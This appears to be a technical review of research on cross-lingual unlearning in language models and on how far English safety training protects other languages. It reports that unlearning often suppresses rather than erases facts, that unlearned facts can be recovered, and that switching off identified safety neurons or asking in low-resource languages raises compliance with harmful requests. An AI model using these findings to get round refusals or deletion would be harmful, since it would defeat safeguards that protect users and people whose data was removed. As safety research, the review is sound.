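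| Model and method | Unlearned in the language of teaching | Unlearned in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, "I don't know" | 88 | 13 |
| Gemma, "I don't know" | 89 | 29 |
| Gemma, NPO | 80 | 27 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 74 | 57 |

Xiang and colleagues emphasize that the three methods gave similar patterns, but the amount of unlearning that carried over to other languages differed widely. Gradient ascent carried over about twice as much as the other two, even though it removed less in the language of teaching. Some of this carryover may be general damage to the model, which would lower its scores in any language. The Gemma figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

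Gemma's results also illustrate why the language of teaching matters. After learning about the authors in Russian, the model scored 62 on German questions. Unlearning in either Russian or English reduced that score by 48 points, but unlearning in German reduced it by only 19. A developer who finds that a model reveals a secret in German might therefore need to unlearn it in another language. Lu and Koehn likewise found that the original language of a false claim affects which unlearning works.

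### Erasure or suppression?

To find out what unlearning changes inside a model, Xiang and colleagues recorded Qwen's representation of each question at its last token in every layer, then measured the cosine similarity between the representations before and after unlearning. The representations stayed nearly the same in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only in the later layers. English questions and their translations also stayed about as similar to each other in the early and middle layers as before unlearning.

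If unlearning mostly changes the last layers, which in the three-stage picture only put an answer into words, it may suppress the answer while leaving the underlying fact in place. The representations also did not return to those of the original model, which had never learned about the authors. If unlearning had undone the teaching, they should have. Xiang and colleagues recovered much of the apparently forgotten knowledge from the unlearned models, which is more direct evidence of suppression.

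On its own, the layer comparison would be fairly weak evidence. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so small changes add up, and the later layers could differ most even if unlearning had changed every layer equally. Training a model to reply "I don't know" also has to change its representations near the output, whether or not it removes the fact. Xiang and colleagues caution that similar representations do not prove that the model is retrieving the same facts.

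If the last layers, where the suppression happens, each served only one language, unlearning in English should not have lowered the model's Turkish score by 55 points. At least part of what unlearning changes must be shared between languages, perhaps a general tendency to decline questions about certain people. For the woman in Lyon who wants her address deleted, this means the model could stop giving it out in every language without having deleted it.

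### Evidence that forgetting mostly stays in one language

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, about the TOFU authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of those authors in one language at a time. They were more negative about carry-over, concluding that the effects stayed mostly in the language used for unlearning.

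The table shows the per-token probability of the correct answer in six of the ten languages after unlearning in English. The model in the "never taught" column had learned only about the other 198 authors.

| Asked in | Never taught | Taught | After gradient difference | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Korean | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
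| Russian | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The "never taught" column gives the floor for each language, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the taught knowledge disappeared:

share forgotten = (taught − after) / (taught − never taught)

For French, this is 0.72 / 0.86, or 84%, with gradient difference, and 0.28 / 0.86, or 33%, with NPO. Across the nine languages other than English, the averages are 51% with gradient difference and 16% with NPO. "Mostly confined" fairly describes the NPO results, but not the gradient difference results after English unlearning. NPO also caused less forgetting in English itself, which accounts for part of the gap. Gradient difference went too far in English, making the correct answer less probable than it was for a model not trained on it.

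Per-token probabilities can make an answer look more intact than it is. For an answer of 20 tokens, a fall from 0.96 to 0.68 per token cuts the probability of the whole answer from 44% to about 0.04%. But the model may still give the same fact in other words. When asked in French where Al-Kuwaiti was born, the model trained to unlearn in English with NPO still answered Kuwait, while the one trained with gradient difference answered Paris. Xiang and colleagues scored the meaning of answers, so the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable.

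Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also found that carry-over differed by direction, and gave examples in which unlearning in a language with less training text affected English more than the reverse. Which direction is stronger seems to depend on the method. With a version of gradient difference that also penalizes changes in predictions on the retain set, unlearning in Russian lowered the English probability to 0.19, while unlearning in English lowered the Russian probability only to 0.35. With NPO, unlearning in English had the slightly larger effect, lowering the Russian probability to 0.76, while unlearning in Russian lowered the English probability to 0.83. Similarity in syntax predicted carry-over better than similarity in sounds, but its correlation with carry-over was only 0.35 to 0.40.

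Unlearning worked differently for stereotypes than for facts about authors. In a separate test, the same researchers gave Aya multiple-choice questions about national stereotypes, such as which nationality a wealthy person has, and trained it in English to choose "Unknown". It then chose the stereotyped answer less often in all ten languages. Aya had presumably picked up these stereotypes during pretraining, and the same reply was correct for every question, so it could learn one general habit instead of forgetting many separate facts. The researchers had to add a penalty to stop the model from giving neutral answers to unrelated questions too, which suggests that the habit spread easily.

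## Can forgetting be confined to one language, and what else does it damage?

Ordinary unlearning methods have so far failed to confine forgetting to one language. In a benchmark built to test this, forgetting spread almost completely to nine other languages. The models also seemed to forget many similar facts, although part of that apparent loss may come from how the researchers scored the answers. A method that subtracts part of a model's weights appears to do better, but the evidence for it comes from its inventors.

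### Two opposite goals

Shao and colleagues built their benchmark, CLLPU, from Wikipedia articles about events after the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so that the model was unlikely to know the facts already. They paired each target topic with a similar one, such as the opening and closing ceremonies of the 2024 Olympics, then matched individual facts of the same type. The model should forget the target fact and keep the matched one.

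The benchmark has 800 such pairs. In 500 of them, the model should forget the target in every language. In the other 300, it should forget the target only in the language assigned to that topic, so each of the ten languages has about 30 targets. Every fact has one main question and three rewordings, in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai.

The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all the facts in all ten languages. They then ran unlearning in one language at a time and asked questions in all ten. The six methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and a variant of each of the last two. SimNPO resembles NPO but compares the answer's average log-probability per token with a fixed margin instead of with the original model. The variants give more weight to the facts the model is slowest to forget, and they scored much like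 the methods they modify. Every method except gradient ascent also trained the model on the neighboring facts, but only in the source language.

These are the results for universal forgetting. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1:

| | Targets, source language | Targets, other languages | Neighbors, source language | Neighbors, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
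| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the targets | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues call this forgetting incomplete because the targets always scored higher in the other languages than in the source language. On average, though, every method pushed the targets below 0.21, the score of a model that had never learned them. The larger gaps are between particular pairs of languages. After gradient difference in Bengali, the targets still scored 0.52 in English, while the same method in English left a score of only 0.01 in Bengali. Gradient ascent in English or Japanese brought the targets close to zero everywhere, but in Arabic it left an average of 0.22 in the other languages.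 For the woman in Lyon who wants her address deleted, the language in which the model forgets least matters more than the average.

When forgetting should have stayed in one language, the results looked much the same:

| | Targets, source language | Targets, other languages | Neighbors, source language | Neighbors, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
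| Gradient ascent | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gradient difference | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

In the source language, SimNPO worked as intended: the targets fell from 0.82 to 0.10, and the neighbors barely changed. In the other nine languages, the targets should have stayed at 0.81 but fell to 0.15, a loss of about 0.65, while their neighbors lost about 0.45. If the targets suffered the same general damage as their neighbors, then roughly 70% of their loss in those languages was unrelated to their being targets.

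The failure is less surprising given that the methods in both tests used examples only in the source language, so nothing in the training distinguished forgetting a fact in every language from forgetting it in just that one. A developer who wanted to confine the forgetting could add the target facts in the other nine languages to the retain set, which Shao and colleagues did not try.

### Why did neighboring facts survive only in the source language?

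The likely reason is that retain data mainly protects the language it is written in. A training step that makes one fact less probable also affects similar facts, to the extent that their gradients align. Training on those similar facts in the source language reverses the damage in that language. The damage remains in the other languages unless the repair spreads to them as fully as the damage did.

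This explanation is an inference, because the study did not vary the language of the retain data, but several results fit it. With gradient ascent, which used no retain data, scores on the neighbors were no higher in the source language than in the others. With NPO in Arabic, they were 0.60 in Arabic and averaged 0.03 in the other languages. Even in the source language, scores on the neighbors were up to 21 points lower for reworded questions than for the main ones, though part of that gap may predate unlearning, because the model had learned the facts only from the main questions.

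Retain data was not enough to protect neighbors under gradient difference, where they scored 0.28 in both the source language and the others. The method's forgetting loss has no lower limit, so it may have overwhelmed the retain data. The way Shao and colleagues selected models also exaggerated the contrast somewhat. They saved a version of the model after each pass through the data and chose among them by source-language scores, which favored versions that preserved neighbors in that language.

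Two other studies suggest that such damage is avoidable. Xiang and colleagues also used retain data only in the language of unlearning, yet the model's knowledge of the facts it was supposed to keep changed very little. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found the reverse of the CLLPU pattern, in that retained facts lost the most probability in the source language. In both studies, the retain set was about a hundred times larger than the forget set. In CLLPU the two sets were the same size, and the researchers chose neighbors as similar to the targets as possible.

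### Right answers in the wrong language

Unlearning can also change the language in which a model answers, which can make it seem to have forgotten facts it still knows. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, invented 40 people and taught two models their birthdays, jobs, religions and other details in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They then used gradient ascent and gradient difference to make the models forget some of these people, in English only.

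One of the models, Qwen2-7B, afterwards gave no exactly correct answers in English, German, Russian or Korean about the people it was meant to forget, and almost none about the people it was meant to remember, because it answered nearly every question in Chinese. When ChatGPT judged the content of the answers regardless of language, it marked 50% of those about the people to be forgotten as correct, and 92% of those about the others.

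Random guessing would get about 20% of these questions right, because several have only two or three possible answers, so a score of 50% still shows considerable knowledge. But the forget-set scores are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the set apparently had only 14 questions, and a single answer changes the score by about 7 percentage points.

Hwang and colleagues measured the confusion by splitting each answer into overlapping sequences of three to six words and counting the share that were not in the question's language. Qwen2's share was 100% for English, German and Russian questions and 96% for Korean ones. Llama 3.1 answered English questions in Spanish, but mostly answered other questions in the right language. Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English text, hardly ever switched languages.

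The researchers suggest that a model with closely aligned languages can satisfy gradient ascent by moving probability from the English answer to the same answer in another language. This explains Llama 3.1's behavior well, but it explains Qwen2's Chinese answers to German questions less well, since the training never penalized German. The confusion disappeared when the researchers ran unlearning in all five languages, and it did not occur when they had taught the facts only in English.

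The same problem could explain some of the damage in CLLPU, where a correct answer in the wrong language would usually get a low word-overlap score. For models that had unlearned in English, Shao and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the answers were correct. With SimNPO in the confined test, the score for the targets in the other languages still fell from 0.85 to 0.17, but the score for the neighbors fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

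English might do less damage as a source language than most, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a breakdown of nine topics, three each for English, Chinese and Japanese, the neighbors averaged 0.28 in other languages by word overlap, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between topics. With so little variation, the three English topics cannot have averaged more than about 0.39. The judge's score of 0.77 is about twice that, even though the two measures gave similar scores before unlearning. The models may have been answering correctly, but in English or in different words.

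The spread of forgetting therefore looks real. The damage to neighbors is probably smaller than the word-overlap scores suggest, but there is still some. In the universal test, the judge's score for neighbors in other languages fell from 0.77 to 0.64 with SimNPO and to almost zero with gradient ascent.

### Damage that general tests miss

Developers often check an altered model on a general benchmark, which can be very misleading. Shao and colleagues used Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with 900 questions in each language. In the confined test, gradient ascent lowered the average Belebele score only from 0.81 to 0.79, even though accuracy on the neighboring facts had fallen from 0.83 to 0.08 in the source language. SimNPO preserved those facts far better but scored only 0.65 on Belebele. A developer who relied on Belebele would have chosen gradient ascent, the method that did the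 most damage to related knowledge.

Belebele puts the relevant passage in the prompt, so a model can answer without recalling any facts. The model also only has to choose among four options, which it might manage even if it can no longer write a sensible reply.

General damage can also appear in an unexpected language. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues measured how well their model predicted ordinary web text after unlearning. Unlearning in English raised perplexity by an average of 0.55 across ten languages, and unlearning in Farsi raised it by 1.44. In four of the ten cases, perplexity rose most in a language other than the one used for unlearning. After unlearning in Hindi, for example, it rose most in Farsi.

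Unlearning that goes too far can even reveal what a developer tried to delete. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to infer which facts a model was trained on from the probabilities it assigns them. Shao and colleagues compared forgotten facts with similar facts the model had never been taught. If the two were indistinguishable, the forgotten fact would be more probable in half of the comparisons. It was more probable in 97% of them before unlearning, but in only 20% after universal forgetting with NPO. An attacker could therefore identify the forgotten fact in about 80% of comparisons by choosing the less probable one.

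### Subtracting what the languages share

The main evidence that confinement is possible comes from a different kind of unlearning. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, proposed subspace projection, which has three steps:

1. **Identify.** Replace the model's weights with random ones and train the network only on the knowledge to be removed, one layer at a time. Each layer's new weights are the product of two thin matrices, so the result T spans only a few directions.
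2. **Discriminate.** Do the same for related knowledge that the model should keep, which gives a matrix T_o. Then remove from T any part that lies along the directions of T_o.
3. **Remove.** Subtract what is left, T′, from the original weights: W′ = W − T′.

The second step uses Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization. If v is one of the main directions (singular vectors) of T, and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of T_o, then

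v′ = v − Σ [(v · u_j) / (u_j · u_j)] u_j

For example, if v = (3, 4) and the related knowledge uses only the direction (1, 0), then v′ = (0, 4). Subtracting v′ does not change the shared first direction.

Without the second step, removing the 70-billion-weight Llama 2's ability to solve math word problems also cut its accuracy on plain arithmetic from 99% to 63%. With the second step, arithmetic stayed at 96%, while word problems still fell from 48% to 9%. But when the researchers tried to remove arithmetic and keep word problems, arithmetic fell only to 83%. They suggest that the weights for arithmetic lie almost entirely within those for word problems, which would leave little to subtract.

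*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, a January 2026 paper also by Lizzo and Heck, applies the method to languages. They translated TOFU, a test about invented authors, into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and found a matrix for each language. They separated the part that all the languages shared from the residual specific to each one. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's residual made it forget them only in that language.

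If this is right, recalling a fact in Hindi requires both a shared component and a Hindi-specific one. Removing the Hindi-specific component would then confine the forgetting to Hindi, which the CLLPU methods failed to do, although the fact would remain in the model.

The paper describes the side effects inconsistently. Its abstract says that removing the shared part "harms all languages", but its results section says that every language kept strong general performance. The two statements agree only if "harms" refers to the loss of the targeted facts. The results section also reports that removing a residual caused a modest loss of general ability in the targeted language and almost none elsewhere. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. In an October 2026 follow-up, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*,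 Lizzo and Heck write more cautiously that removing a residual "primarily affects" its own language.

There are other reasons for caution. Lizzo and Heck invented the method and have applied for a patent on it. Nothing guarantees that a matrix trained from random weights will match the directions in which the pretrained model stores the same facts, so the case for the method rests on its results. And in ordinary use, without the separation into shared and residual parts, it did not confine forgetting either. This table shows Llama 3 after unlearning 20 authors in English:

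| Tested in | Forget quality (p-value) | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 97% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 86% |
| Italian | 0.249 | 85% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 78% |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 0.040 | 69% |

The p-value comes from a test comparing the model with one that never learned about those authors. A value above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting, but it means only that the test found no clear difference. Forgetting spread to every version except Hindi in its usual script, and the side effects were smallest in English, much as in CLLPU.

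Unlearning in Devanagari Hindi did even worse. It failed to remove the facts in English (p = 0.002) but still reduced the model's general performance in English by 31%, so unlearning in one language can evidently damage performance in another without removing the facts there.

### Do newer models forget more evenly?

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* also compares Llama 3 with Llama 4, and Mixtral with the newer Magistral. It reports an obvious improvement in cross-lingual unlearning and suggests that success depends on how well a model handles multiple languages. The detailed results support this for side effects more than for forgetting:

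| | Cross-lingual cases above p = 0.1 | Average performance kept in those languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 9 of 20 | 76% |
| Llama 4 | 10 of 20 | 86% |
| Mixtral | 5 of 20 | 40% |
| Magistral | 6 of 20 | 63% |

Some cases got worse in the newer models. For example, after English unlearning, the p-value for Hindi in Latin letters fell from 0.174 in Llama 3 to 0.095 in Llama 4. Magistral also started with an advantage, because its p-value in English was already 0.01 before any unlearning, compared with less than one in a trillion for Mixtral. Magistral had probably learned the facts less thoroughly. Each newer model differs from the older one in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

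### Why do the studies disagree about spread?

The results for unlearning range from mostly confined to almost universal:

| | Taught in | Questions to forget | Measure | Forgetting in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, "I don't know" training | One language or all five | 40 | Meaning | 13 to 20 points out of 100 |
| Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, NPO in English | All ten | 40 | Probability per token | 16% |
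| Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, gradient difference in English | All ten | 40 | Probability per token | 51% |
| Shao and colleagues, NPO, universal goal | All ten | 500 | Word overlap | 117% |

The percentages are the share of the taught knowledge that the model lost. A figure of 117% means the model did worse than one that had never learned the facts.

Whether the facts were taught in one language or all of them explains little of this. When Xiang and colleagues taught facts in all five languages instead of one, the average loss in other languages rose only from 13 to 20 points. The other two studies both taught facts in every language and still reached opposite conclusions.

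The size of the forget set does not explain it either. In the confined part of CLLPU, the model had to forget about 30 facts at a time, fewer than in the other two studies. The forgetting spread just as far as with 500.

The size of the forget set does distort some of the statistics, though. For Llama 3 before any unlearning, the p-value was 0.001 when the test used the questions about 2 authors and about 10⁻²¹ when it used those about 20. The model had not forgotten anything in either case, but a test with ten times as many questions detects much smaller differences. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* takes lower p-values with larger forget sets as evidence that unlearning becomes harder, but part of that trend may come from the test's greater sensitivity.

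The choice of measure matters more. Switching measures raised Qwen2's score on supposedly forgotten facts from zero to 50%, and the choice may have roughly doubled the apparent loss in CLLPU's neighbors. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because CLLPU's judge scores also showed that the targets had nearly disappeared in other languages.

The best remaining explanation is how hard each method pushed the model to forget. Within single studies, gradient ascent and gradient difference spread forgetting two to three times as far as gentler methods. How hard NPO pushes depends on the constant β. Both studies used NPO, but Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues set β to 1, while Shao and colleagues chose between 0.1 and 0.5. Once an answer had become a hundred times less probable, Shao and colleagues' CLLPU runs were still pushing 9 to 39 times as hard as the runs with β set to 1. No study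 has varied β while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is still an inference.

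## Does safety training in one language protect users of the others?

Safety training in English gives users of other languages some protection, but how much depends on the behavior and the model. Training on English examples of less toxic writing has lowered toxicity in many languages. Training on English refusals has carried over less reliably, and models still refuse harmful requests more consistently in English than in Korean or Bengali. In 2026, several overlapping research teams tried to close this gap by training only the small parts of a model that seem to handle refusals. The models then complied with far fewer harmful requests, but the choice of which weights to train explains only some of the improvement.

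### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 pairs of English continuations, each with one toxic and one not. They tested the models in 17 languages with about 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, and sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. It also gives the continuations' perplexity, measured with a separate model. Higher perplexity indicates less fluent text.

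| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion weights | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

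Toxicity fell most in the two smallest models. This probably has little to do with their size, because the researchers trained all the weights of those two and less than 2% of the weights of the others.

The training also made the models' text less fluent and, in the larger models, more repetitive. Li and colleagues tested the larger BLOOM on general knowledge and reasoning in four languages and found almost no change. But on MMLU, a test with four options per question, the model scored 27% to 29% both before and after training. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had very little ability to lose on that test.

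### How English examples can change other languages

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which some unlearning studies used to teach models to reply "I don't know". Here q is the probability of the non-toxic continuation and p that of the toxic one, with q₀ and p₀ their values before training. Differentiating the DPO loss shows that each training step moves the weights in the direction

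w (∇log q − ∇log p), where w = 1 / (1 + (q p₀ / (p q₀))^β)

The factor w starts at one half and shrinks as the non-toxic continuation becomes more likely relative to the toxic one. With β = 0.1, w falls to 0.39 when the ratio of q to p has risen a hundredfold, and to 0.20 when it has risen a millionfold.

The subtraction may help explain why the training's effect spreads to other languages. Both continuations are in English, so the parts of the two gradients that only make English text more probable should largely cancel. This leaves the parts that distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, which other languages are more likely to share.

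Li and colleagues looked for the shared part in mGPT's feed-forward layers. Each unit j in such a layer adds

f(u_j · x) v_j

to the model's representation of the text. Here x is the representation coming into the layer, u_j and v_j are the unit's input and output weights, and f is a function that lets through little except positive values. For English training on this unit to affect Spanish, a toxic Spanish prompt must produce an x that activates the unit, and v_j must make toxic Spanish words more probable.

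The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize toxicity in English comments, then found the 100 units, out of 196,608, whose output weights best matched the classifier. Of these 100, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several promoted related words in more than one language. One promoted words connected with propaganda and corruption in English and Russian. Reducing the activity of these 36 units cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

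After DPO, the same units were less active in every language. This is good evidence that the languages share units that produce toxic text and that English training suppresses them. Some of the improvement may have come through other parts of the model, since the training changed every weight in mGPT. The units also remained after training. Earlier work on English had found that DPO leaves a model able to write toxic text but teaches it to avoid activating the units responsible, much as unlearning often suppresses a fact without erasing it.

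To predict which languages would benefit most, Li and colleagues took 200 prompts and their translations and measured how often the English prompt closest to a non-English one in the model's internal representation was its translation. This retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, but they also had the least training text of the 17 languages, so it is hard to separate the effect of alignment with English from the effect of data share.

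### Why are refusals more uneven?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three widely used models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. These are some of the compliance rates, in percent:

| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Thai | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
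| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 |

Rates were much higher still in Yoruba, which has far less training text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 complied over six times as often in Japanese as in Russian, though it seems to have been trained on more Japanese, judging by the text it produces without a prompt.

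These results conflict less with the toxicity results than they seem to. Korean did poorly in both studies, and the studies measured different things. The table shows how safe the models ended up, but their safety training may have included several languages, so it doesn't show how far English training spread. Li and colleagues measured the change from a known English intervention, and only in languages their toxicity scorer could handle.

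Refusing may also be harder to transfer, because a model must first recognize that a request is harmful and then decline it. Wang and colleagues found that the mechanism for declining is largely shared across languages. Refusal corresponded to similar directions inside the models in all the safety-trained languages they examined, though *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that this does not extend to Bashkir and Tajik.

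The first part appears weaker outside English. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly the models separated harmful from harmless requests, using the silhouette score:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a request's average distance from other requests of its own kind, and b its average distance from requests of the other kind. The average score is near 1 if the two groups are far apart and near 0 if they overlap. For Llama 3.1 it was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. Gemma 2 scored 0.31 in English and 0.28 to 0.29 in those three languages, which fits its more even refusals. But separation does not explain the differences between languages very well. Llama 3.1 had its lowest score in German, where it complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests.

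### How researchers look for shared safety neurons

If languages share the parts of a model that produce refusals, a developer might be able to strengthen those parts directly. Researchers usually look for them much as they look for a language's subnetwork. In each language, they pick out the neurons that respond most to harmful requests, or matter most for refusing them, and drop any that also matter for ordinary requests. They then keep the neurons that several languages share.

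Three studies from 2026 use versions of this procedure. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) switched off each neuron in the attention layers in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. In every layer, they selected the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on 802 harmful requests with refusals, then removed any that were also in the top 3% for 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers.

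In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used the same numbers of requests and the same 3% cutoff, but scored each feed-forward unit by multiplying its activity by its gradient. They then built "pathways" by linking two units in neighboring layers if harmful requests tended to activate them together, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second.

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, examined the outputs of feed-forward layers. If Δ is an output's average activity on harmful requests minus its average on safe ones, and s is its typical variation within each group, its score is

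z(Δ/s) + z(Δ)

where z rescales each quantity to make outputs within one part of the model comparable. The first term rewards outputs that distinguish the two kinds of request reliably, and the second rewards large differences. The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring outputs in each of six languages, and called those on all six lists the safety kernel.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
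|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model | Attention layers | Feed-forward units | Feed-forward outputs |
| "Shared" means | English and one other language | English and one other language | All six languages |
| What they trained | All English safety neurons | All English safety pathways | Only the shared outputs |
| Size of that part | 0.51–0.57% of weights | 0.46–0.71% of weights | 0.12–0.15% of outputs |

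The first two studies therefore trained the full set of English neurons, not just the shared ones, on the theory that the model would learn to use more of them for other languages.

The overlap in the third study is far too large to be chance. In Qwen3, each language's list contained 0.57% of the outputs, so six random lists would almost certainly have had nothing in common, but these lists shared about a fifth of their entries. The shared outputs may not concern safety in particular, though. The requests in the six languages were translations of one another, so an output that responds only to a topic such as weapons or drugs could appear on every list.

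### Do the three studies find the same thing?

To test whether their neurons matter, all three teams switched them off and measured compliance again. This table shows by how many percentage points compliance rose on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests translated into many languages:

| | Llama 3.1: all safety neurons | Llama 3.1: shared only | Qwen3: all safety neurons | Qwen3: shared only |
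|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 36 | 6 | 33 | 12 |
| Miao and colleagues | 17 | 10 | 33 | 35 |
| Xie and colleagues | 50 | 45 | 60 | 53 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed compliance by less than 3 points in every case, so each team did find neurons that refusals depend on. But the first study's neurons are in the attention layers, so they cannot overlap with the feed-forward neurons in the other two. The shared neurons accounted for about 90% of the total effect in the feed-forward outputs, but in the attention layers for only about a sixth in Llama 3.1 and a third in Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of the shared neurons as comparable to that of the full set, but their numbers do not support this.

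All of these sets could matter even if safety is not stored in any one of them. A refusal probably depends on a long series of steps, from recognizing the request to choosing the first words of the reply, and disrupting any step would stop it. None of the teams tested whether its set still matters once another team's set is switched off. The studies also share several authors and much of their method, so they are not fully independent evidence.

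Overlap figures from Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict their further claim that languages with fewer safety neurons are less safe. On average, 94.7% of the top neurons for ordinary requests in English were also top neurons for harmful ones, compared with 91.0% in Bengali. With a 3% cutoff, that leaves about 0.16% of neurons as safety neurons in English and 0.27% in Bengali. By this definition, a shortage of safety neurons can't explain why the models refuse less in Bengali.

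### Are English refusals enough?

All three teams trained their chosen neurons on harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation. Two of them also tried using only the English examples. These are average compliance rates on MultiJail, in percent:

| | Before training | English examples only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 10.9 | 23.5 | 1.6 |
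| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 8.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Miao and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3 | 15.2 or 28.1 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Adding other languages helped every time, but the effect of training on English examples alone ranged from a large improvement to a large deterioration. For Gemma 2, the two studies found opposite effects. On AdvBench-x, another set of translated harmful requests, English-only training raised the model's compliance from 7.8% to 42.9% in the first study and lowered it from 3.8% to 1.2% in the second. One team trained attention weights and the other feed-forward weights, which might explain the difference, but neither tested this. Miao and colleagues also give two different starting rates for Qwen3, so it is unclear whether English-only training made that model worse or slightly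 better.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compared English and multilingual training without restricting either to selected neurons. The study applied DPO to a Llama model that had lost its safety training, using either 2,889 English examples or the same number in each of 12 languages. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, the multilingual examples spread refusals more widely, but that set was also 12 times as large. A fairer test would divide 2,889 examples among the 12 languages.

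Multilingual training seems to protect languages that it leaves out, which is encouraging for developers who can afford to translate refusals into only some languages. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 without any Bengali examples, and its compliance in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one benchmark and from 73% to 15% on the other. With Bengali included, it fell to 6% and 1%. When Miao and colleagues left out five languages one at a time, Gemma 2's average compliance in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail.

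### How much depends on choosing the right neurons?

Improvement in a language can come from that language's own examples, from other languages, or both. Miao and colleagues separate the two with the same first-order approximation that predicts how a training step in one language affects another. Suppose a developer trains on English and Bengali refusals together, minimizing L_E + αL_B, and changes only the weights in a set M. If g_E and g_B are the slopes of the two losses for each weight, then

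change in L_B ≈ −η Σ (g_E g_B + α g_B²), added up over the weights in M

The first term is the contribution of the English examples, which depends on whether the two gradients align. The second is the contribution of the Bengali examples, which always helps because it is a sum of squares. For example, with two trainable weights, g_E = (2, −1), g_B = (1, 1) and α = 1, the first term is 2 − 1 = 1 and the second is 1 + 1 = 2, so two thirds of the improvement in Bengali comes from the Bengali examples.

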